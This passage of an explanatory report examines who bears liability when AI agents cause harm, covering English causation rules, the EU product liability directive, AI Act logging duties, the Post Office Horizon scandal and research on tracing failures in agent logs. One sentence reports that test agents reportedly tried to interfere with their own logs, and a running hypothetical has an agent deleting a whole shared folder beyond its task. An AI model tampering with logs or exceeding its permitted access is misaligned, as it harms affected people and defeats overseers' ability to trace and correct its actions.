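The test fails when there are more careless parties than the harm required. Suppose three companies carelessly let their agents flood a storage service with requests, and any two of the agents would have been enough to crash it and corrupt its files. Each company could truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its agent. The final statement also discusses "material contribution to damage", under which a party's breach may be enough if it contributed materially to a single harm. Mishcon de Reya reports that courts already apply this approach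 in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not extend to AI.

Courts apply a different exception, named after the *Fairchild* case of 2002, when science cannot establish which defendant caused an injury. The claimant then only has to show that each defendant materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that no court has used this exception outside personal injury. It would be a poor fit for a deletion that nobody can trace because a company kept no log, since the evidence is missing because of the company's choice rather than the limits of science.

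A claimant must also show legal causation, and a later event can break the chain between a careless act and the harm. The taskforce compares a general-purpose AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable when a criminal uses its knife. But according to Freshfields, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

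That sentence appears in Freshfields's discussion of causation, so a claimant would still need to show a duty and a careless act to hold a developer liable. It means that the letting company could not argue that the agent's choice of folder broke the chain of causation, much as California's AB 316 bars it from blaming the agent's autonomy. A deliberate lie by the software firm would not necessarily protect the letting company either, because the point of testing a tool is to find out whether its label is true.

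### Objections to the taskforce's approach

The taskforce concludes that English law can generally deal with AI without a new liability regime. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers was less confident in its February response to the draft, warning of a "justice gap" if a court decided that behaviour an AI had learned for itself broke the chain of causation. The final statement's position on autonomous acts makes such a ruling less likely, but the gap remains for behaviour that nobody could foresee.

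The association's practical objection, that some claimants may never find a lawyer, is harder to answer. An injured person usually has no access to the software, and nobody knows how much allowance a court will make for the missing evidence. A law firm that takes the case therefore runs a large risk, and the statement's flexible principles help only people who can afford to go to court.

A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, criticises English law more broadly in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems, and it wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. In the letting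 company's case, that would not always be the developer, since only the company could decide how much of its storage the agent could reach.

Strict liability would avoid many of these difficulties, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. If no one is at fault, according to the taskforce, the person harmed bears the loss. On 8 October the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, compensating people for destroyed data and letting courts presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year.

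### The EU's list of responsible companies

The EU has already made that change in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they cause harm years later. Suppose, then, that the letting company is in an EU country and all the software involved first went on sale in 2027.

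The definition of a product includes software, so the software firm is the manufacturer of the clean-up tool. The tenants need no contract or special relationship with the firm. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, which would protect a hobbyist who publishes a tool for agents. A company that gives away a tool as part of its business is still covered.

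The agent developer is the agent's manufacturer, and is also liable for a defective component that someone connected to the agent within the developer's control, which includes connections the developer authorised or consented to. If the developer supplied the clean-up tool with its product, it is liable for the tool's defect too. If the letting company found the tool in a public registry and connected it, the developer has a good defence, because under the directive's recitals, making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent.

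The model developer may be liable as the maker of a component. The directive has no exception for general-purpose models, but the model itself must be defective and must have made the agent defective. The model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the agent developer never checked which folder a call would affect. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that had published a warning about the behaviour could hardly use that defence.

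The letting company is not on the directive's list, because using a product does not make anyone its manufacturer. A user can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then putting it into service, but writing an allow rule on the manufacturer's settings page is unlikely to qualify. The directive therefore does not cover the engineer and the manager, whose decisions would be central to an English trial, and the tenants would have to sue the company under national law or the GDPR.

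The company's carelessness does not reduce its suppliers' liability either. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party contributed to the harm. The software firm could not make the tenants seek part of their money from whoever wrote the rule, but it might later recover some from the company under national law. It also could not use a contract to limit what it owes the tenants, although AI vendors' terms commonly include such limits.

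### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how the maker presented and labelled the product, its foreseeable uses and its likely effect when connected to other products. A tool labelled "non-destructive" that deletes files would clearly be defective. It is harder to show that the agent is defective, because people cannot expect software to make no mistakes, and the fact that a better product exists does not by itself prove a defect.

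If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so, a factor that bears directly on approval software. A classifier that misreads a vague request and approves a mass deletion has failed at its purpose. The program that checked the letting company's allow rule did not fail in this way, because it applied the rule correctly.

### Whose files the directive protects

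Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the letting company cannot claim for its leases, invoices and accounts. Its owner could not claim for them personally either, because the directive covers the destruction of data only if the data "are not used for professional purposes".

The tenants are natural persons, and the passport scans are private documents to them, but the letting company had used the scans to check its applicants. The directive does not specify whose use matters. It excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, but omits the word "exclusively" for data. According to the recitals, data with any professional use are excluded. The software firm would therefore have a strong argument that the scans are business records, regardless of whose passports they show.

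If the shared storage also held a folder where tenants kept their own letters or photos of their flats, those files would fit the directive's wording much better, because only the tenants used them. Even then, the tenants would have to show a loss. A tenant who still has the passport can scan it again in a minute, and compensation for distress depends on national law.

If the agent had instead closed a request for a boiler repair and a tenant had been poisoned, the suppliers could face a large claim without proof of carelessness, because personal injury is covered whatever the purpose of the data.

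### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and all 27 member states must have theirs in place by 9 December. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) and *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, both track their progress. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven others had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

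If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but tenants generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. They might have a claim against the state for its delay. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so tenants in Belfast could soon have rights against a software maker that tenants in London lack.

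The national laws will differ on some points. For example, Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden plan to make one of the presumptions about missing evidence easier for claimants to use, and it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

### The logs that the AI Act requires

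Another EU law, the AI Act of 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The listed areas include recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and essential public services.

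Most of the agents in the cases so far would fall outside the duties, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, even though the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its access. An agent that books repairs and tidies files is not high-risk merely because it can delete things, and neither is a coding agent such as the one at PocketOS or an agent that buys plane tickets. Software that ranks job applicants, as Workday's allegedly does, is on the list of high-risk uses. The letting company's agent could also be high-risk if the company used it to assess the creditworthiness of prospective tenants.

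For most high-risk systems, the Act also does not specify log fields as detailed as those in the proposals for provenance records. It does not expressly require the log to record who wrote an approval rule or what label the publisher gave a tool. A provider could plausibly comply and still leave an investigator unable to tell why the clean-up call went ahead.

### What a missing record changes

English courts have some freedom in handling gaps in the evidence. A&O Shearman reports that a court may draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably, if the defendant added to the uncertainty by failing to record or keep information. Bristows says the draft statement also allowed for shifting the burden of proof on particular facts. Experts could also run the agent again with different inputs or safeguards to see what it would probably have done. But no rule guarantees claimants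 this help, and English courts presume that computers work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The directive gives claimants firmer rights. Once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, its product is presumed defective, though it can try to rebut that presumption.

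That presumption applies when a company withholds a log, but not clearly when it failed to create one, because the company then had no log at its disposal. Other presumptions may help a claimant in that case. A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. So the AI Act's logging duties could help a claimant win a product liability case, but only if those duties cover the system involved.

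A presumption also helps claimants who face excessive difficulties, "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity, if they show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The words "in particular" leave some room to argue that a missing log creates such a difficulty.

| State of the record | Likely effect in England | Likely effect under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm has logs but withholds them | The court can order disclosure and draw inferences against the firm | The court presumes that the tool was defective |
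| The agent developer's product never logged the folder | The court may treat the claimant's evidence generously | No automatic presumption, unless the law required the log |
| The letting company lost its own log | Inferences against the company, but not against its suppliers | No presumption against the suppliers for that reason alone |
| A complete log shows that the call obeyed the rule | The company may still be liable for a careless rule | The tool may still be defective |

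The third row matters most for a policy's author. In England, if a letting company cannot show which rule approved the call, or what anyone did to test the tool, the tenants can more easily make their case against it. The company's own case against the software firm is also weaker, because a court has little reason to be generous to a claimant that lost the evidence.

Under the directive, the tenants may be unable to get the most useful record, the letting company's log of the approval. The directive's disclosure rule covers only what the parties to the case hold, and the tenants would be suing the suppliers. The letting company would not be a party unless the tenants also sued it under another law. Otherwise, they would depend on national procedure or on a request for their personal data, which might not reveal the approval rule or who wrote it.

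A company can comply with the AI Act by keeping its logs for six months, but injured people have three years to bring a claim under the directive, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. English law generally allows six years for claims in contract and negligence, or three for personal injury. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have complied with the AI Act but no longer have them as evidence when a claim is brought.

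In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault. It could have covered a careless deployer, such as the letting company, as well as a careless developer. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure rules would have helped the tenants little because the repair agent is not high-risk, but the presumption could have helped them if the court found it excessively difficult to prove that the defendant's fault had caused the agent's output.

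## Post Office Horizon: records that blamed the wrong people

An inaccurate log can do more damage than a missing one, which can leave an injured person without a case. From 1999, Britain's Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls at thousands of branches, in many cases when no money had gone missing. The Post Office treated these figures as proof that the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had lost or stolen the money.

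Courts convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of a public inquiry's report, published in July 2025. The Law Gazette puts the figure at more than 900. The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that at least 59 others had contemplated suicide. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, the company's chairman put compensation so far at over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people.

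### How a shortfall became a personal debt

Most sub-postmasters were self-employed shopkeepers who ran a branch under contract. Horizon stored each sale, payment and cash delivery under the login of the person at the counter. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the sub-postmaster entered how much was there. If the branch had less than Horizon calculated, the difference was called a shortfall.

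The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded payment for shortfalls without establishing what had caused them. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. A sub-postmaster could pay, accept the amount as a debt or call a helpline, but had to close the accounts before starting the next period.

Some subpostmasters who could not pay the shortfalls declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting even when it could not prove theft. Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while the helpline was telling her how to correct it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

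### Faults, remote access and borrowed names

The High Court examined the Horizon software in *Bates v Post Office*, a claim by 555 sub-postmasters. In the Horizon Issues judgment (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that faults in the software could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original system was not remotely robust, and that the version that replaced it in 2010 was better but still had many faults.

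One fault affected branches that sent cash to smaller outlets. In 2015, the screen at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed a £24,000 shortfall, although no cash was missing. Fujitsu found 112 instances of the same fault at 88 branches over five years.

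Another fault removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen if the user cancelled at a particular point while closing the accounts, but left it in the Post Office's central records. It affected about 60 branches. Post Office and Fujitsu staff met in 2010 to discuss the fault, and the notes of their meeting record concern about court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. One solution they considered was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry directly into a branch's accounts, but they noted that this could lead to questions about tampering.

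The Post Office publicly denied for years that anyone could alter a branch's transactions remotely, but Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so. The High Court found that Fujitsu could add, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the original system, an engineer could insert a transaction that looked as if the sub-postmaster had made it. Until 2015, Fujitsu's logs for its most powerful user accounts recorded when engineers logged on and off but not what they did in between.

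Sometimes the software had acted on its own. In 2012, a connection failed while a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, was taking a bill payment, and Horizon automatically reversed the transaction. The data that investigators normally received showed the reversal under the sub-postmaster's name and didn't indicate that the software had made it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, warned in a 2013 report that people could misinterpret such data in prosecutions.

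An entry under a sub-postmaster's name could have come from the sub-postmaster, a colleague using the same login, the software, or an engineer working remotely. Remote access probably caused far fewer of the false shortfalls than ordinary faults did, but as long as it was possible, the name on an entry could not prove who had made it.

### The accuser kept the evidence

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled on appeals by 42 former sub-postmasters in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited*. The Post Office had prosecuted all of them itself between 2003 and 2013, using the right of private organisations in England and Wales to bring criminal cases. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the records. Fujitsu had built the Horizon software, stored the data and supplied expert witnesses to vouch for it.

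The judges quashed 39 of the convictions and criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation, according to New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021). They held that the 39 could not have had a fair trial, and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The Post Office had treated losses shown by an unreliable system as certain and left defendants to prove that there were none. The other three appeals failed because the prosecution's case had not depended on Horizon. The lawyers Patel and Smith (2021) call the judgment a rare finding that a private prosecutor put its own interests ahead of its duties to the court and the defence.

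The Court of Appeal also considered advice that a barrister, Simon Clarke, gave the Post Office in 2013. Clarke concluded that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. Clarke also recorded being told of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about problems with Horizon. The best records, the detailed transaction data, were of little use to defendants because Fujitsu charged for retrieving the data beyond a yearly allowance, and in many cases the Post Office did not obtain it or did not disclose it.

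Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024 through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. Most people now rank the scandal among the biggest miscarriages of justice in England's recent past, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The sub-postmasters were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and responsibility higher up is taking much longer to settle. Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. The rest of the inquiry's report was due in September 2026 at the earliest, and the police are waiting for it before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. No one from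 the Post Office or Fujitsu appears to have stood trial over the prosecutions.

### The presumption that the computer was right

A change in English law made such convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the burden of proving that it worked properly returns to the party relying on the record.

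Meeting that standard was harder than it may sound, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the necessary evidence. A sub-postmaster could describe a strange shortfall without knowing that dozens of other branches had reported the same thing. Seema Misra's lawyers tried repeatedly to get more of Horizon's data before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

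The Post Office had supported the change in the law. Computer Weekly reported in 2021 that the Post Office had written to the Law Commission about the proposal in 1995, before Horizon was installed. An organisation that prosecutes people using its own computer records benefits if courts presume those records are accurate.

The old rule might not have protected the sub-postmasters. A police officer told Computer Weekly that the police used to have to prepare "system statements" about whether a computer worked. Fujitsu's staff gave evidence in support of Horizon even without such a rule, and would presumably have signed these statements as well. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate that did not reflect the state of the firm's controls. A statement that a system works is useful only if its author has to list the known faults and the other side can check the list.

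### Reform in 2026

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings. An AI agent's log contains both kinds of evidence. In the letting company's case, the coordinator's request is a recorded message, but a classifier's decision to approve a call is generated by software. Courts would need to decide which rule applied to each entry.

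Two attempts to change the law failed in the House of Lords. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. She argued that a lone defendant cannot "look in the black box", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment and in March proposed a milder one. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

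She withdrew that one too. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also described a letter in which she had set out stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. In his view, their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem of how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. She also called for a fuller review of the presumption (Parallel Parliament).

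On 1 May, the committee that writes the procedure rules approved a narrower change for computer records that contain hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and used to prove what they state. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working in every case that used its output. Ministers were to consult the peers on the draft. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay rules unchanged. No later reform appears to have followed, so the presumption still applies.

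The committee's concern is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now uses some computer record. Chakrabarti's second amendment largely addressed it by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. But neither her amendment nor the draft rules would have helped the letting company's tenants much, because their claim would be civil. Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules as well.

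### An agent's log with a person's name on it

Suppose the letting company's agent had worked through the maintenance coordinator's login. The storage host would have logged the agent's 09:15 deletion of the whole shared folder under her account. Someone reading only that log would wrongly conclude that she had deleted the folder, just as someone reading Horizon's data would have concluded that the Lepton sub-postmaster had reversed the payment.

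The company would also have reasons to leave it that way. It employs the coordinator, faces claims from the tenants and keeps the log that records her request. If it persuaded everyone that she deleted the files by hand, nobody would ask about the engineer's allow rule or the manager's signature. The agent developer would have a similar conflict of interest if it hosted the log, because the record might reveal a defect in its product. An agent may also interfere with the log, as OpenAI's test agents reportedly tried to do.

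Different safeguards address different parts of the problem:

| What went wrong with Horizon | Safeguard for an agent's log | What the safeguard cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the evidence and had a stake in the result | Independent custody, with an outside body receiving a copy of each entry as the software writes it | Correct an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it |
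| Defendants did not know about faults at other branches | Disclosure of known faults to anyone whom the record is used against | Reveal a fault that nobody has found |
| Engineers could change stored data | Tamper evidence, which exposes later changes | Expose a false entry that someone adds as a new one |
| Entries by software and engineers appeared under users' names | Separate identities for the user, the agent and support staff | Show who was using a borrowed login |

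Disclosing known faults would probably have helped the sub-postmasters most. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it in the *Bates* case. A sub-postmaster with that log could have compared a shortfall with faults at other branches. Agent developers similarly collect fault reports from many customers, while each customer sees only its own incidents. A developer that relies on its own activity logs to blame a user should have to disclose known faults in the agent, the approval software and the logging, with other customers' details removed.

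Tamper evidence of any kind would have made less difference. Fujitsu already protected Horizon's archived files with checksums, short codes that change if the data changes, and its witnesses cited them in court. The checksums could show that nobody had altered the archive since Fujitsu stored it, but not that the Dalmellington branch had really sent out £32,000. A court that heard only about the checksums could easily have trusted the figures more than it should have.

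Independent custody lets an accused person get the record without asking their accuser for it. It works best alongside a second record from a different source, such as a customer's receipt or the bank's record of the same payment. The custodian also needs to be financially independent of the company that keeps the original, because a supplier that earns most of its income from that company would have some of Fujitsu's reasons to stay quiet.

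### Where the comparison breaks down

Horizon was conventional accounting software. It did not choose its own actions to reach a goal, and no automated approval policy screened its transactions. Its history is evidence about how organisations treat computer records, but not about how often agents make mistakes or how to divide blame between a policy's author and a tool's registrant.

Horizon often showed losses that had never happened. The letting company's files are certainly gone, so an investigator only has to find out who or what deleted them and why. That is usually an easier starting point, because the storage host and the tenants can confirm the loss without relying on the agent's log. The closest parallel to Horizon would be an agent that keeps a company's accounts and reports that an employee has taken money, because the same system might produce both the accusation and the evidence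 for it.

The Post Office was also unusual in prosecuting so many people. A company in a dispute over an agent is more likely to sue, dismiss an employee or refuse a refund. A misleading log could decide a civil case more easily than a criminal one, because a civil claimant only needs to show that their account is more likely true than not. But the Post Office used its contracts to hold sub-postmasters responsible for whatever Horizon showed, and Anthropic's commercial terms similarly make a customer responsible for all activity under its account. Such a term can determine who pays without being evidence of who took the action.

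## Experiments in tracing harm through agent logs

People were wrongly blamed on the basis of Horizon's records because many of the entries were false. Even when a log is accurate, somebody has to find the step that caused the harm, and an agent's log can contain dozens of steps. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well AI models can do this, a task they call failure attribution. Others have proposed measures of how complete a log is, and formulas for dividing responsibility once the facts are known.

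### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this research uses Who&When, a benchmark that a team from Pennsylvania State University, Duke and other institutions released in 2025. It contains 184 logs in which several AI agents worked on a task together and failed. Of these, 126 average about 9 steps and 58 average about 29. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition behind these labels. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the agents succeed when they continue from that point with the step corrected and everything before it unchanged. The correct label is the earliest decisive error. For example, one agent might copy a wrong price at step 4 and another might use it in a total at step 9. The correct label is step 4 if correcting that step would have saved the task. This is the but-for test from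 English law, with a rule for choosing between several causes.

In the original tests, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Those are poor scores, since Jin and colleagues report that always choosing the first step is right in 16% of the short logs and 2% of the long ones.

Even a tracing program with a perfect score would miss much of what an investigator needs to know, because it can pick only from the agents' own actions. In the letting company's case, it might correctly pick the step at which the agent entered the whole shared folder, but it could not pick the engineer's allow rule or the software firm's false label, since neither is a step in the run.

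### Stronger models and shorter logs

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best 2026 result on all 184 logs. Its method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. It improved an existing method, CORRECT, by shortening the log before a language model read it. The filter, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like, then scores each step of a failed run by how far it departs from that pattern. It keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, along with those that directly led to or followed from them.

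The filter added 8 percentage points to CORRECT's accuracy at naming the step and improved all five other methods the researchers tried. Accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer, probably because irrelevant text hides the error. But a filter that looks for unusual steps could discard a harmful one that looks routine, as the letting company's clean-up call did.

Newer models also do better without a filter. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several models to find the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had similar scores for the step and named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. The percentages fit a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark, so they are only roughly comparable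 with the other results:

| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the first step | 16% | 2% |
| AgenTracer, a small model trained for the task | 37% | 21% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simply asked | 52% | 36% |
| CORRECT with the DuoTrace filter | 59% | 31% |

The two trained methods in the table learned from other failed runs. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a model trained partly on runs in which its developers had inserted faults. ReCast analyses a language model's internal activations as the model processes the log, and learns which patterns accompany the decisive error.

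ReCast scored much higher, 91%, on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted a fault, so they knew where each failure began. ReCast had trained on other failures from the same benchmark, and may partly have learned to recognise how its creators insert faults. The benchmark is also easier, since choosing a step at random is right 26% of the time. For failures that arose without deliberate interference, the best methods still identify about half the steps correctly. That accuracy can help a developer decide where to look first, but a court could not rely on it to decide who caused a loss.

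Zheng and colleagues found another reason for poor results. When they asked a small model, Qwen 7B, to check the short logs one step at a time, it named the right step in 13% of them. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal activations found the right step in 48%. The activations apparently contained information about the error that was missing from the model's answers. Methods that use this information may improve tracing, but they score each step without giving a reason, so a company accused on that basis would have little to dispute.

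### Fuller logs and a different choice of step

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the logs, this omission would prevent a developer from reliably identifying the cause of the failure. The paper introduces another benchmark, TraceElephant, built from 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Each log includes the agents' inputs, configuration and tool results, and comes with a working copy of the system so that investigators can rerun it.

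Fuller logs made tracing more accurate. With everything available, a tracing agent identified the right step in 30% of cases and the right component in 66%. Without the inputs and the descriptions of the system, these figures fell to 17% and 54%. Letting the agent rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. These results are compatible with DuoTrace's, because DuoTrace removes steps that probably do not matter and fuller logs add missing facts about the steps that do.

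Human experts with the full record did not always agree either. Their first independent labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Chen and colleagues also define the failing step differently from Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses the error, the failing step under their definition is the missed check, because the run could have recovered until then. Under Who&When's definition, it would be the invention, provided that correcting it would have saved the run.

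In the letting company's case, one definition points to the agent's choice of folder, while the other could point to the policy check, but only if that check was supposed to catch excessive deletions. Annotators can't tell from the log whether it was, and they have to know what each component was supposed to do before they can label the run. The "right answer" therefore already includes a judgment about duty.

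### Attribution completeness and chain depth

A tracing program cannot follow a chain of authority that the log did not record. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, defines two measures of how much of that chain an auditor can recover. The chain runs from the executor, which is whatever carried out the action, back to the person or organisation that started the work. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

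Take ten actions by the letting company's agent, each with a true chain of four links: tool, agent, coordinator and company. The log preserves seven of the chains in full:

| Number of actions | Links in the log | Links that count for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Tool, agent, coordinator, company | 4 |
| 1 | Tool, agent | 2 |
| 1 | Tool | 1 |
| 1 | Tool, coordinator, company | 1 |

Attribution completeness is 7/10, or 70%. Chain depth is (7 × 4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/10, or 3.2 links out of a possible 4. The action in the last row counts for only one link, although three parties appear in the log, because nothing connects the tool to the coordinator without the agent's entry.

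Both measures give every relevant action the same weight. If the seven complete chains are for plumbers' appointments and one of the three incomplete chains is for the deletion, the company scores 70% but still can't fully trace the action that affected the tenants. A company should therefore report completeness separately for actions that can do serious damage. Both measures also require someone to know the true chain, which is possible in a test but often not after an incident, when a missing delegation may leave no sign that it existed.

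Nian and colleagues tested parts of the problem but did not report either measure for a working system. Their scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. The most common problem was a tool that accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings suggest that such projects are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan did not measure the records themselves. Tests of Aegis, the group's program for checking tool calls, showed that signed records of individual calls are practical.

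The third experiment, which comes closest to attribution, deals with text that has lost its log, such as a report that several agents wrote and someone pasted into an email. As each agent writes, software uses a secret key to subtly adjust the agent's word choices, leaving a statistical mark. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part. In teams of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82–87% of the text. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, it correctly attributed only about 22–24%, though the alternatives reached 4% at most.

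Someone has to set up the marks beforehand, and the marks identify who wrote a passage rather than what caused a tool call. They could help show which agent wrote a misleading instruction, but not who approved the deletion that followed. The researchers acknowledge that their own group built all three tools and that they have not yet fully audited a single system.

### Signed delegation chains and dependency graphs

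An ordinary log entry names the account that made a request. A signed delegation chain also lets an outsider verify how that account got its authority. For the clean-up call, it could work like this:

1. The letting company signs a statement that the coordinator may manage the repair files.
2. The coordinator's software signs a narrower statement that lets the agent archive old repair photos until 5 p.m.
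3. The agent signs a statement that lets the clean-up tool act on one folder.
4. The storage host verifies the signatures and checks that no statement grants more than the one before it.

With this chain, the host would have rejected the request to delete the whole shared folder, because the agent could not pass on authority it did not have. Besanson proposes a related rule, authority intersection, to stop agents from gaining power by passing work to one another. Card networks' payment mandates for ag

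 purchases also rely on signed limits.

A delegation chain restricts an agent only as much as its first links do. If the IT administrator had signed a statement allowing the agent to delete anything, every later signature could have been valid and the files would still have been deleted. Nian and colleagues add that delegation tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards.

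A dependency graph records which earlier outputs each step relied on, which a chronological log usually omits. The agent might have chosen the shared folder because of the coordinator's request, a list of folders it had just read, or an old manual that gave the wrong location for the photos. If the graph connects the folder argument to the manual, an investigator knows to ask who wrote the manual and why nobody updated it.

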